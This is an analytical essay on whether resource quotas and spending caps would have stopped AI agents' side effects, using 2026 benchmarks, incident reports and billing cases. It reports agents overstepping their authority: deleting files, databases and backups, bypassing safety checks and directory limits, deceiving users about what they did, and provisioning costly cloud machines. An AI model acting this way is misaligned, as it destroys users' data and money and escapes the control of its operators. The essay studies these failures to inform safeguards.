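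Suppose an agent has $100, and its score on some auxiliary goal equals the number of dollars it can get. If it spends $60, the score falls by 60. If it instead makes a trade that turns the $100 into $1,000, the score rises by 900. Attainable utility preservation penalizes the trade fifteen times as heavily as the spending. A $50 cap on money *used* would block the spending but might well allow the trade, if the agent needs to put in only $10 at a time. To block the trade, the operator needs to cap money *held*, for example by limiting the account balance to $200.

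Among ordinary quotas, a total-byte quota limits what an agent uses, while memory limits and service quotas limit what it holds. Only a cap on holdings helps against an agent that accumulates power, but together the two kinds of cap correspond fairly closely to the two halves of the attainable-utility penalty.

Resource quotas still leave a gap. The essay compares attainable utility to the additional dollars one could get within a year by acting as well as possible, rather than the dollars one already has. An administrator's password takes up only a few bytes of disk space, yet it may give access to a thousand machines. A cap on what the agent holds doesn't limit that access until the agent uses the password to start a machine. Attainable utility preservation would penalize the agent as soon as it got the password, provided that its world model shows what the password can be used for.

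The same essay describes an impact budget, the closest thing to a quota in this literature. Its unit is the penalty for one tiny action, such as making a single paperclip. Designers allow the agent a small number of units and raise the number slowly until the agent becomes useful. The essay also lists ways to cheat, such as delaying an effect until after the period the budget covers. An agent could similarly cheat a daily traffic quota by spreading a data leak over several days.

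*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility also measures only the agent's own options. The hope is that an agent which preserves its own ability to use the files will also preserve the user's. Caps on what the agent holds lack even that connection to the user's options. If an agent deletes the user's only copy of a thesis to make room for its own output, the deletion leaves it with more of its quota.

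## What share of agents' side effects would a quota have stopped?

Researchers first measured side effects in toy worlds like the grids above. DeepMind released a set of these, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in 2017, and SafeLife, from 2019, measures what an agent disturbs while it builds and clears patterns on a grid. Benchmarks from 2026 give language-model agents command lines and office tools, so we can ask how much disk space, memory, processing or bandwidth each kind of damage takes.

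### Damage in tasks that agents complete

*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies *harmful success*, in which an agent does its job and also causes damage nobody asked for. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines. The script must also work when run again, without adding the same content twice. One agent met this requirement by having the script empty the second file.

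Chen and colleagues started from 200 ordinary shell-scripting tasks, each with a hidden test that checks whether the solution works. A language model rewrote each task slightly, leaving out a detail or giving the agent more freedom, and wrote a second hidden test to detect one kind of damage. An agent then attempted the new version. If it passed the first test and triggered the second, the task became a candidate. Otherwise the model revised the task and the agent tried again, up to five attempts. This produced 1,046 candidates, and the 150 that scored highest in a quality check by language models became the benchmark.

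Four stronger agents, none of which had helped build the benchmark, then attempted the 150 tasks. On average, they completed 95.1% of the tasks, but they caused the damage in question while completing 58.2% and avoided it while completing only 37.0%. The safest agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 44.7% without causing the damage.

These figures overstate the base rate, because the benchmark includes only tasks in which an agent had caused harm. The first rewrites, made before the model had any failed attempts to learn from, led to harmful success in 16% to 21% of cases. Even that range overstates the rate in everyday work, since the model was trying to provoke harm. Some of the tests may also be wrong, as human reviewers checked 25 of the 150 tasks and judged 84% of those valid.

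A task can involve more than one kind of harm, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The agent acts on something outside the task, such as a neighbouring folder, in 58.0% of tasks. It deletes, wipes or truncates a file in 51.3% and corrupts data in place in 34.0%. It makes files too widely accessible in 23.3%, changes a service or the system configuration in 14.7%, and mishandles log files or folders in 12.7%. It exposes passwords or other secrets in 7.3%.

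None of these needs unusual disk space, memory, processes or bandwidth. Emptying a file frees disk space, and opening a file to every user on the machine takes one short command. The closest to an exception is an agent that searches the whole disk when it should have searched one folder. It reads more than the task requires, but a limit on reading speed would only slow the search.

The agents were already under quotas. Chen and colleagues gave each container one processor and half a gigabyte of memory, and stopped each run after 600 seconds. The four agents still produced nearly 350 harmful successes. Agents can therefore do a lot of damage within a small quota, but we can't infer from this what share of all damage a quota would allow. The researchers built the tasks under the same limits, so a harm that needed two gigabytes of memory could never have become a candidate. The tests also check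 only the state of the sandbox after the run, and a process that used most of the machine's resources for five minutes and then stopped might leave no trace there.

### Wrong emails and unwanted invitations

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABench, a set of 201 office tasks with simulated email, calendar and support-ticket tools. Each task has a list of the changes the user authorized, and a program counts any other change as *collateral damage*. Eleven models each attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. They met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and caused collateral damage in 15.2%.

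Every task contains one of four traps:

- **Ambiguity.** The user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but Alice sent two with that subject. The agent picks one without asking. Models made an unauthorized change in 38.8% of runs on these tasks.
- **Mis-targeting.** The agent replies to an older email, or to a similar one from a different sender (7.8%).
- **Cascade.** The agent moves a meeting, as requested, and also sends new invitations to outside partners (6.5%).
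- **Overreach.** The agent replies to a customer about an outage, as requested, and also comments on an internal ticket about it (11.0%).

All of this takes almost no computing. An ordinary text email is a few kilobytes, and a reply to the wrong customer uses as many resources as a reply to the right one, so the separation condition fails. SABench does impose a quota, a cap of 16 steps per run, but the damage fits easily within it. The 337 runs with collateral damage contain 421 unauthorized changes, so at least 253 of those runs contain exactly one. A step cap low enough to prevent a single change would also prevent the agent from doing the task.

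A small change can still matter. In 169 of the 337 runs, at least one unauthorized change was visible outside the user's workspace, typically because the agent had sent someone a message. The benchmark doesn't measure severity, so the changes in the other 168 runs could be as minor as a stray comment on an internal ticket.

The rate of collateral damage varied widely between models. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met almost the same share of goals (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek caused collateral damage in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. In a further experiment on 115 tasks, instructing three models to confirm before acting cut collateral damage by 52% to 71%, but the share of goals they met also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

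As with VeriHarm, the overall rate depends on how the researchers chose the tasks. Not all of an office worker's requests contain a trap. SABench's tools also give an agent no way to fill a disk or run up a bill.

### Coding agents that do too much

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of harms. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

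The benchmark has 500 such scenarios. Qu and colleagues ran them on four coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands) with six underlying models, for about 7,500 runs. The agents went beyond what the user had authorized in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model.

The software around the model often affected overstepping more than the model did. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which is designed to prompt the user before continuing. These prompts don't seem to have made OpenHands less useful. Across the models that both programs ran, it completed 74.8% of tasks, compared with 69.9% for Claude Code.

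Stating the limits in the request also helped, at least in some scenarios. In a separate set of 76 scenarios, Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the prompt described what the user consented to. When Qu and colleagues removed that description, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs. In the main benchmark, which varies several other features at once, the overstepping rates for the most and least explicit prompts differed by only 2.6 percentage points.

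The scenarios cover 24 kinds of overreach. Qu and colleagues give a rate for each kind from a repeat of the benchmark with 11 of the combinations. Those rates work out to 536 overeager runs out of 5,500:

| What the agent did | Overeager runs | Unusual resources needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed safety checks or changed configuration | 152 | None |
| Exposed personal data or gathered credentials | 88 | None |
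| Deleted files or data | 82 | None |
| Acted on files that might have changed since it checked them | 81 | None |
| Removed obstacles or altered shared infrastructure | 30 | None |
| Overstepped in Git, the system that stores a project's history | 29 | None |
| Violated software licences | 25 | None |
| Installed packages beyond what the task allowed | 17 | Some disk space and download traffic |
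| Probed a network or sent data out | 2 | Some traffic |
| Everything else | 30 | Little or none |

Only the packages and the network activity use a resource that a quota might usefully limit, and together they account for 19 of the 536 runs (3.5%). A quota would probably have stopped a smaller share, because one that leaves room for the packages a project needs will usually leave room for one more.

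When people checked a sample of the results, the automatic judge's false alarms all concerned files that might have changed since the agent looked at them. Leaving out those 81 runs raises the share to 4.2%. The measurement of network activity is also incomplete, because Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their logger could miss something an agent sends to an outside service. None of the 24 kinds is about exhausting a machine's resources, so an agent that started a thousand processes would count only if it also did something on the list.

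### What users report

A benchmark's designers decide which harms it contains, so the share that a quota could stop depends partly on their choices. User reports are better evidence of what goes wrong in practice.

For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 problem reports from GitHub, a code-sharing site, about 13 AI coding models and the tools built on them. Three language models voted on which reports might describe a safety failure and selected 789. Three people then read these and confirmed 547 incidents in which an agent had caused harm during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. They rated 326 of the incidents high or critical in severity.

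The researchers gave each incident one or more labels. These are the labels that bear most on quotas, along with the most common ones:

| Label | Incidents | Share of 547 | What a resource quota could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating an instruction or constraint | 221 | 40.4% | Nothing in most cases |
| Destructive operations | 134 | 24.5% | Nothing |
| Authorization bypass | 100 | 18.3% | Nothing |
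| Deception about what the agent did | 86 | 15.7% | Nothing |
| Leaking secrets | 44 | 8.0% | Stop some, if it bans all traffic |
| Resource exhaustion | 14 | 2.6% | Keep the machine usable |
| Resource overprovisioning | 2 | 0.4% | Limit the bill |
| Execution looping | 2 | 0.4% | End the loop |

The last three add up to 18 incidents, or 3.3% of the total. If all four incidents in the bottom two rows also had the resource exhaustion label, there would be only 14 different incidents, or 2.6%. **So a resource quota could have limited the damage in about 3% of the confirmed incidents.**

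Even among these incidents, quotas would have helped more in some cases than in others. In one case of resource exhaustion, an agent found a process using 401% of a processor, or about four processors at full load, and responded by starting more servers in the background. A cap of two processors would have protected everything else on the machine but slowed the agent's own work further. One of the two overprovisioning cases is an overpriced Azure database, which calls for a spending limit rather than a resource quota.

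In an execution loop, an agent keeps repeating a series of failing tool calls. In the published example, the agent kept hitting file errors and the provider's rate limit. The rate limit is a kind of quota, but it only slowed the loop. A cap on the total number of calls would have ended it.

In one of the destructive operations, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and wrote 555 lines that didn't work. At 40 bytes a line, the deleted code would come to about 137 kilobytes. The user estimated the loss at 23 days of work.

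A quota wouldn't prevent authorization bypass, in which an agent gets around limits on where it can go and what it is permitted to do. In the published example, an agent used `../`, which means "the folder above", to leave its assigned directory and edit another project's files. Editing a file takes the same resources in either directory.

### How firm is the 3%?

The published counts add up to nearly 1,000 labels for 547 incidents, so many incidents have several labels. An incident in which an agent overloaded a server and then deleted a database, for example, would count under both headings. A quota might have prevented the overload but not the deletion. The 3% is therefore the share of incidents in which a quota could have limited at least part of the damage, and the share it could have prevented entirely is probably smaller.

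The figures on financial loss support the opposite conclusion, but they are inconsistent. Al Hasan and Biswas count 48 incidents with a financial loss, 8.8% of the total, and write that overprovisioning was the main cause. But they label only two incidents as overprovisioning, which could explain at most two of the 48 losses. They don't address this discrepancy, but users may also have counted money they had paid for an agent's failed attempts, or the value of their own lost time. The only financial loss they describe in any detail is the Azure database.

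If those 48 losses all came from using too many resources, the total would rise from 18 incidents to at most 65, or 12%, because the Azure case is already among the 18. If a complete ban on network traffic would also have stopped all 44 leaks of secrets, the total would reach 109, or 20%.

Both assumptions overstate what quotas can prevent. A user can lose money because an agent broke a website, and a spending cap wouldn't prevent that. Blocking the sandbox's network access doesn't stop the agent framework from sending whatever the agent reads to the company that runs the model. Even under both assumptions, a quota could have stopped only one in five incidents.

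The reports are a biased sample, as Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge. Users tend to report failures that are severe and easy to see. They notice a missing folder at once, but a forgotten cloud machine may run for months before anyone looks at the bill. Its owner might then complain to the cloud provider instead of the maker of the coding tool. Companies, where agents are most likely to have access to a large cloud account, often deal with incidents privately. All of this would make resource problems look rarer than they are.

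The selection of reports may have had the same effect. The researchers removed ordinary bugs that didn't affect operations, and their filter favoured clear cases at the risk of missing poorly documented ones. It might have excluded a report that said only "my laptop froze while the agent was running".

When a quota works, the user also has little to report, as when a cloud provider refuses an agent's request for 500 machines. Many of the users who did report incidents presumably had some limits already, if only the provider's defaults. So the 3% is closer to the benefit they could have gained from additional quotas than to the full benefit of quotas.

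The reports also run only to January 2026, and most of them concern a few popular tools, above all Claude Code. The mix of failures was already changing during the study, so the share of resource problems could have risen or fallen since then. For example, the number of new incidents in which an agent lost track of earlier context fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models able to take in more text may be the reason, though they can't confirm it.

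Finally, the 3% is a share of incidents and isn't weighted by how large each one was. A few very expensive resource failures could make quotas worth having even if such failures are rare. But deletions can also be very expensive, and they are far more common.

### Large harm at almost no cost

In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, almost 480 files a second. A processor quota could have slowed the deletion, but even at half the speed, the user would have had only about three and a half minutes to notice and step in, and some files would have been gone within the first second.

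The other deletion took nine seconds and happened at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The startup's founder writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the live database and all the backups of the storage volume with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken.

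The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the lost records covered several months and that the founder blamed Railway's infrastructure as well as the agent. The data loss turned out to be temporary, according to Wicho's *Cruce de cables* (2026), but PocketOS could not have counted on getting the data back, and quotas played no part in the recovery.

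The agent needed almost no resources to do this. A request to a cloud provider is a short text message, usually no more than a kilobyte or two, and sending one takes a single process and very little memory. The provider's machines then delete the data outside the sandbox, where its meters don't measure the work. A service quota on the cloud account wouldn't have helped either, because it limits how much the account holds, and a deletion reduces that.

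PocketOS could have prevented the deletion only by keeping the agent from contacting Railway at all, or from deleting anything there. A traffic quota that allowed some contact would have made no difference. The quota of 1 GB a day in the earlier example would have allowed a million requests of one kilobyte each.

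## Would quotas have stopped the runaway cloud bills?

The harm in a runaway cloud bill, unlike that in a deleted database, is the resource use itself. A plan that costs thousands of dollars needs far more machines, traffic or model calls than one that costs five dollars, so the separation condition is easy to meet. Quotas should therefore work better here than against any other kind of damage. How much money a particular cap would have saved depends on what it counts and whether the provider checks it before or after the agent spends the money.

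### Five large machines for a hobby network

DN42 (Decentralized Network 42) is a network that hobbyists run to practise the technology behind the internet's backbone, linking their servers and passing traffic between them. On 9 May 2026, an AI agent asked to join. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the request, in which the agent explained that its user wanted an index of the whole network. The agent had until the following week, when its key to the user's account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, would expire. Its instructions barred it from writing code in git repositories, so it asked an administrator to register it.

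To build such an index, a program has to run a *port scan*, which means contacting each address and trying its numbered ports to see which services answer. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports community estimates that a server rented for $5 a month could have done this.

The agent planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case a machine failed. It chose five m8g.12xlarge machines, each with 48 processors and a network connection of 22.5 gigabits per second, so any one could have carried the planned traffic alone. It added load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, and functions on Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand. The agent listed all this in a template for CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds whatever a template describes. It then applied the template repeatedly, which duplicated the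 whole set.

Nothing blocked the agent, because the operator had given it full access to the account. About a day later, the operator noticed a card charge of $6,531.30, and AWS later agreed to reduce the bill to $1,894. The key's expiry date was the only limit anyone had set on the total. At the same average rate, a full week of spending would have cost about $45,700.

If the account had had a service quota of 32 processors, AWS would have refused the agent's first request for a machine, because each machine needed 48. When part of a new template fails, CloudFormation by default removes everything else it has just built from that template, so it would have removed the load balancers and the bill would have been close to zero.

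The agent might then have tried a smaller machine. According to AWS's *EC2 Linux Pricing*, the next size down has exactly 32 processors, so the quota would have allowed one. It costs 8.61 yuan an hour in AWS's Chinese regions, or roughly $30 a day. A day's use would still cost six times the monthly price of the server the agent needed, but only a small fraction of the actual bill.

A quota on processors doesn't limit everything AWS charges for, though. At the same Chinese price per processor, the five original machines would have cost about $220 a day, so most of the $6,531.30 must have come from the duplicates or from other services, such as outbound traffic. Lan Tian's account has sections headed "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", so DN42's members may have deliberately run up part of the bill. There would have been very little traffic to waste with no machines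 running, but a single 32-processor machine could have sent a lot.

An agent with full access could also ask AWS to raise the quota. InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own account within the company's organization. The company then uses a *service control policy*, a rule it imposes on the account, to forbid expensive types of machine. The agent can't change this rule, which works like a limit on an outer control group.

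A spending alert would have done much worse. AWS Budgets, the service that sends the alerts, uses billing data that can be up to 24 hours old. The agent spent $272 an hour on average, so it would have passed a $100 budget after about 22 minutes. The alert might have arrived a day after that, when the operator already knew about the spending from the card charge. If the data had come through in 12 hours, the alert could have saved half the money or more, since the duplicates piled up and the later hours probably cost more than the early ones.

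### Fifteen thousand calls in under an hour

Another agent spent almost eight times as much in under an hour. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security company Mandiant, describes the case, and Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial-services company used the agent to reconcile discrepancies in its accounts and let it read and change the billing databases directly. The failure involved no attacker. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a database's marker for a missing entry), and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record. It made more than 15,000 expensive calls to outside services, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

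This agent was buying calls to a paid service, not machines, so the 32-processor quota that would have stopped the DN42 agent would not have helped. The calls cost about $3.33 each, and the agent made about four a second. A cap of 200 calls per task would have stopped it after 48 seconds, at a cost of about $670, and saved more than $49,000. The agent framework, or a program between the agent and the paid service, would have to check the count before each call.

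Churchill recommends giving such an agent both a total budget and a cap on its rate of calls. The total budget matters more. With a limit of ten calls a minute, the agent would have spent $2,000 in the first hour and still reached the same $50,000 after 25 hours, so a rate limit helps only if somebody checks on the agent in the extra time.

The lowest safe cap on total calls depends on how many calls a reconciliation needs. If an ordinary one takes 20, the operator could choose almost any cap from 20 to a few thousand and still prevent most of the loss. But if an unusually messy set of accounts needs 5,000 calls, a cap high enough to allow them would also allow a runaway bill of nearly $17,000.

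### A database that cost too much every month

In one of the user reports that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, an overpriced database on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, cost $2,400 over six months, or about $13 a day. The DN42 agent spent money about 500 times as fast.

No rate limit would have caught this, because the database didn't send a burst of requests or start hundreds of machines. Its cost was the same each month, so a program that looks for sudden jumps in spending would have found nothing after the first few days. Billing lag hardly matters either, since a day's delay would have added $13.

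Two kinds of limit could have worked. A rule letting the agent create only the cheaper types of database would have blocked the expensive one at the start and saved the difference in price for all six months. Under a monthly spending cap of $100, the database would have reached the cap on about the eighth day. If it had then stayed off until somebody investigated, the owner would have lost about $100 in total and saved $2,300. If the cap had reset every month and nobody had investigated, the owner would have spent $600 over the six months and saved $1,800.

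Both require the owner to have some idea of what the database should cost. An owner who thought $400 a month was normal would have set the cap at $500, and the database would have run for the full six months. The owner had to estimate the right budget to within a few hundred dollars a month, while the DN42 operator could have been off by a factor of a hundred and still saved money. Stopping a database also stops whatever depends on it.

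### Bills that no agent ran up

Other large bills come from attackers using stolen keys, and setting a budget may not prevent them. Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had set a budget of 10 Australian dollars (about US$7) on a Google Cloud account. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*, an attacker found a forgotten key in a published project and sent more than 60,000 requests overnight, running up a bill of about US$18,400.

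At about 31 cents a request, a hard cap of $7 would have stopped the attacker after 22 requests. But a budget of this kind only triggers alerts, so it is a soft limit. The charges also exceeded the account's separate spending cap of $1,400. Tech & Business reports that an account upgrade took effect when spending passed $1,000. The upgrade may also have raised the cap just as spending approached it. Davies needed several days to reach a human at Google support, and Google later waived the charge.

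*The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) describes a simpler version of a cap that moves. Branden Jenkins, head of the billing company Maxio, gave an agent a prepaid token balance. Each time the balance reached zero, the system charged another $1,000 to Jenkins's card and the agent carried on. Jenkins later found out that the agent had spent $1,000 over a weekend. A prepaid balance is a good hard quota because the service stops when the money runs out, but automatic refills remove that limit.

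Attackers stole access keys from a three-person agency's machine on AWS and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock. The agency normally paid $10 to $15 a month, but InfoQ reports that the theft cost it $14,000 in one day. The keys gave access to every model, though the agency's application needed only Haiku, a small, cheap one, and should have cost less than $100. Restricting the keys to Haiku would have made each stolen call cheaper, and a quota on tokens would have limited the number of calls.

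To mine cryptocurrency, a thief has to start machines, which takes time and runs into service quotas, but selling access to AI models requires no machines. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that charges in some such cases passed $100,000 in one day. An agent stuck in a loop of model calls can spend money in the same way, so a quota designed for machines would not limit either the thief or the agent.

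### Billing lag

*Billing lag* is the delay between using a cloud resource and the cost appearing in the billing data. It helps explain why a service quota can act at once while a spending limit often can't. When an agent requests a machine with 48 processors, the provider knows the processor count immediately. It doesn't know what the machine will cost, because that depends on how long it runs and how much traffic it sends. To work out the cost, the provider has to collect the usage, add it up and apply the customer's prices.

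If an agent spends r dollars an hour, the billing lag is L hours and somebody takes another h hours to react, the agent spends about

r × (L + h)

beyond the limit. A cap that stops the service automatically makes h zero, but L remains. A check before each purchase makes both zero, and the most the agent can then overspend is the cost of one purchase.

Here is what the same delay would have cost at the average rate of spending in each case:

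| Case | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure database | $0.05 | $0.55 | $13 |
| DN42 scan | $23 | $272 | $6,531 |
| Stolen keys at the agency | $49 | $583 | $14,000 |
| Hijacked access at $100,000 a day | $347 | $4,167 | $100,000 |
| Accounting agent | $4,167 | $50,000 | $1.2 million, if it had continued |

Any of these delays is tolerable for the database, but even an hour is too long for the accounting agent, and a cap that acts within five minutes still lets through more than $4,000. The delay may therefore matter more than the dollar amount of the cap. With a 24-hour lag, the DN42 bill would be almost the same under a $20 cap as under a $200 cap.

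AWS records events much sooner than costs. Its log of requests, CloudTrail, shows within minutes that somebody has started a machine or called a model. InfoQ therefore recommends setting up alerts on those events before the agent gets its first key. An alert that reached the DN42 operator five minutes after the first large machine started could have saved nearly all the money, if the operator had been awake and read it. The accounting company's agent made about 250 calls a minute, so even a person who reacted within two minutes of an alert would have been too late to save the first few thousand dollars.

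AWS can also act automatically when spending passes a budget, such as by imposing a service control policy on the account, without waiting for a person. But this relies on the same delayed billing data, so a thief with a stolen key can spend for hours before the policy takes effect. According to InfoQ, those hours are enough to account for the agency's entire $14,000 at the price of Claude on Bedrock.

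### The spending caps of 2026

Heaton (2026) points out in *A billing alert is not a spending limit* that, for years, customers of the large cloud providers who wanted spending to stop at a set amount had to build the mechanism themselves. AWS and Google both began to offer one in 2026.

AWS announced its version on 16 September. A customer sets a monthly limit for a project. AWS sends warnings at 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit, and pauses the project for the rest of the month if usage reaches it. In October, only a limited number of customers could use the feature. AWS designed it for experiments and test environments, and advises using it in production only where a brief pause is acceptable.

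The lowest limit a customer can set is $20 or AWS's estimate of the project's spending, whichever is higher. The agency with the $10 to $15 bill could presumably have chosen $20. But in a case like the overpriced database, the owner couldn't set a limit low enough to stop the $400 monthly charge if AWS's estimate already included it.

A $20 limit could have prevented most of the DN42 bill if AWS had enforced it quickly. At $272 an hour, the agent would have reached the limit in less than five minutes. If AWS had paused the project within an hour of that, the total would have been under $300, saving more than $6,200. A pause based on day-old billing data would have saved little or nothing. An agent with full access to the account might also be able to raise the limit, unless the operator keeps that permission separate.

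Google launched its spend caps as a public preview in July and made them generally available in November. Each cap covers one service in one project. When spending reaches the cap, Google blocks further paid use of that service but deletes nothing. Only a few services can be capped. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) lists four: the Gemini API (Google's paid access to its AI models), the Agent Platform, and two services that run customers' programs on demand, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. Aleinikov's *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps* (2026) lists six, and its examples of services that can't be capped include Google's service for managing containers and the gateways that carry traffic out to the internet.

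Ordinary virtual machines are not on InfoQ's list either, so a copy of the DN42 agent on Google Cloud could have rented its five machines without triggering a cap. The caps are better suited to cases like Davies's, where the attacker was calling Gemini models, because Google says its caps on AI services act within minutes. If that theft was spread evenly over eight hours, it cost about $38 a minute, and a cap that took five minutes to act would have let through about $190 beyond the limit.

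The customer still pays that $190, because Google bills any overrun before the cap takes effect. So the cap doesn't guarantee a maximum bill. For an agent as fast as the accounting agent, the overrun alone could be many times the cap.

Google also made the cap reset automatically each month in the final version. In the preview, the service had stayed blocked until somebody lifted the cap by hand. The automatic reset is more convenient for a business that just had a busy month, but it makes the cap a monthly rate limit. If a faulty agent is still running on the first of the next month, it gets a new allowance.

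### Should a hard cap be the default?

These caps protect only the people who set them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that every service that charges by use should come with a hard cap, and that customers who want to remove it should have to tick a box plainly stating that they are responsible for any further charges. Willison thinks an email when spending passes a threshold isn't enough, because it may arrive at midnight and the service can run up thousands of dollars in charges before its owner wakes up.

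Willison raises this now because coding agents make it much easier to start something that costs money. In the past, somebody who rented five large servers had usually learned something about servers first. Now a person can ask an agent for an index of a network and never see a price. That person is also unlikely to know that spending limits exist, so whether limits are on by default matters more than whether they are available.

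The usual objection is that businesses don't want their websites to return errors when spending passes a limit. Willison answers that most businesses and individuals would prefer the errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. Which loss is larger can depend on the business. A shop that takes $2,000 a day and loses its website for the last three weeks of the month loses $42,000 in sales, more than six times the DN42 bill. A hobbyist or a three-person agency testing a chatbot would lose almost nothing from an outage.

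Heaton describes the cap as a choice between two failures, in which either the service stops or the bill grows. Heaton recommends that a company divide everything it pays for by usage into things that should stop and things that must stay up, and suspects that few belong in the second group. Those few need an alert that reaches several people outside working hours, including at least one with the authority to act.

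The worst arrangement is to put an agent and the live shop under one cap. Suppose they share a project with a monthly limit of $1,000, and the agent starts spending $272 an hour. It reaches the limit in less than four hours, and the provider then pauses the whole project, including the shop. The cap saves the company from a large bill, but it also means the agent can take the shop offline without touching its files.

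Separate accounts remove most of this conflict. Heaton advises giving each automated tool its own key and limit, and keeping experiments in a separate project, so that when an agent hits its cap, only that agent stops. With that separation, I think new projects should generally have a low cap by default. The people who would suffer most without a cap are the least likely to set one, while a company that runs a large shop can easily change the default.

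### Whose loss does the cap limit?

Most of the losses so far fell on whoever was paying for the account, and some were negotiable. AWS waived 71% of the DN42 charge and Google waived all of Davies's. Operators can't count on this, and the provider still bore part of the cost because the machines had done the work. But a provider can cancel a charge afterwards, unlike an outage on somebody else's server.

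The DN42 agent risked causing that kind of harm. Most of the network's servers are small machines that volunteers rent with their own money. Port scans are fairly common there and many members don't mind them, but Lan Tian says people usually announce them on the mailing list first, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate. Twenty gigabits per second is too fast for such a network. Spread evenly over a thousand servers, that would send each one 20 megabits per second, or 216 GB a day. A volunteer with a traffic allowance of 1 TB a month would use it up in less than five days.

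The members directly connected to the agent would have suffered more. DN42's members connect to each other through private links, so all of the agent's traffic would first have passed through the few servers that had agreed to connect to it. A small server can't carry 20 gigabits per second, and its owner's other traffic would probably have stopped too.

The 32-processor quota would have helped these people somewhat by blocking the five largest machines. A spending cap is less reliable, as it protects them only because large machines and heavy traffic cost the operator money. If outbound traffic costs 9 cents a gigabyte, $20 pays for 222 GB, which the agent could send in about a minute and a half at its planned speed. Any billing lag would let it keep sending for longer.

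The cheap server would have saved the operator money, but it might not have protected the volunteers at all. Some companies rent out small servers with a connection of one gigabit per second for a flat monthly fee. An agent could send more than 10 TB a day from one of these for $5 a month, without ever reaching a spending cap. A low limit on the scan's speed would have protected the volunteers, along with the announcement and the chance to opt out.

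Besides running up its owner's bill, the accounting agent disrupted live transactions. A cap of 200 calls would have ended the disruption within a minute, but the agent had permission to change the billing databases, and a single wrong change could have affected a customer before the agent reached the cap. Churchill suggests that such an agent should only propose corrections, which a person or a second check would then apply. That rule would have prevented the agent from altering the accounts, though its loop could still have wasted money.

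## How tight can a quota be before real work fails?

Any quota that is too low stops useful work along with the damage. A cap of 200 calls would have suited the accounting agent only if an ordinary reconciliation needed fewer. Researchers have measured how much memory and processor time coding agents' work takes, and how often it fails when the agents get less.

### What a coding agent uses

In the 144 unrestricted runs by Zheng and colleagues, Claude Code tried to fix problems in real software projects. It used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 33 runs and GLM-4.7-Flash, a small Chinese model, in the other 111. The researchers recorded memory and processor use once a second.

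The agent framework used about 185 MB of memory, and this hardly changed while the model was thinking. When the agent ran a test suite or installed packages, memory use rose to between 500 MB and 2 GB, then fell back. The highest peaks reached 2 to 4 GB and lasted only one or two seconds. With Haiku, tool calls took up 28.5% of the time but accounted for 98.5% of the memory bursts above 300 MB.

The most extreme run, on the medical imaging library pydicom, used 264 MB of memory on average and 4,060 MB at its peak, 15.4 times as much. Across all the tasks, peaks ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB, a factor of 20. Peak memory had little to do with how long the agent worked or how much text the model wrote, so an operator could not have predicted it from either. The command and the project mattered far more. Commands on pydicom peaked at about 4 GB on average, compared with 291 MB on streamlink,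 a tool for streaming video.

The same task can also go differently each time. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, and the agent took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. They don't report how much peak memory differed between the runs.

Memory use can also grow during a run. Most agents ran the same test command three or more times in a row, and one did so 56 times. Some of these attempts left up to 502 MB of memory occupied, so a cap that is high enough for the first attempt may be too low for a later one.

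These results all come from one framework. *AgentLens* (2026) compares several and finds that SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, has rare, sharp spikes in memory use, while memory use in some others grows in steps as they accumulate history. Across frameworks, peak memory had almost no correlation with the number of processes started (0.13), so an operator can't work out a process cap from a memory cap.

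### Why the average and the peak both make bad caps

If an operator had capped the pydicom run at its average memory use of 264 MB, the framework would have taken 185 MB and left 79 MB for commands. The test suite needs about 4 GB, so the kernel would have killed it almost immediately every time it ran.

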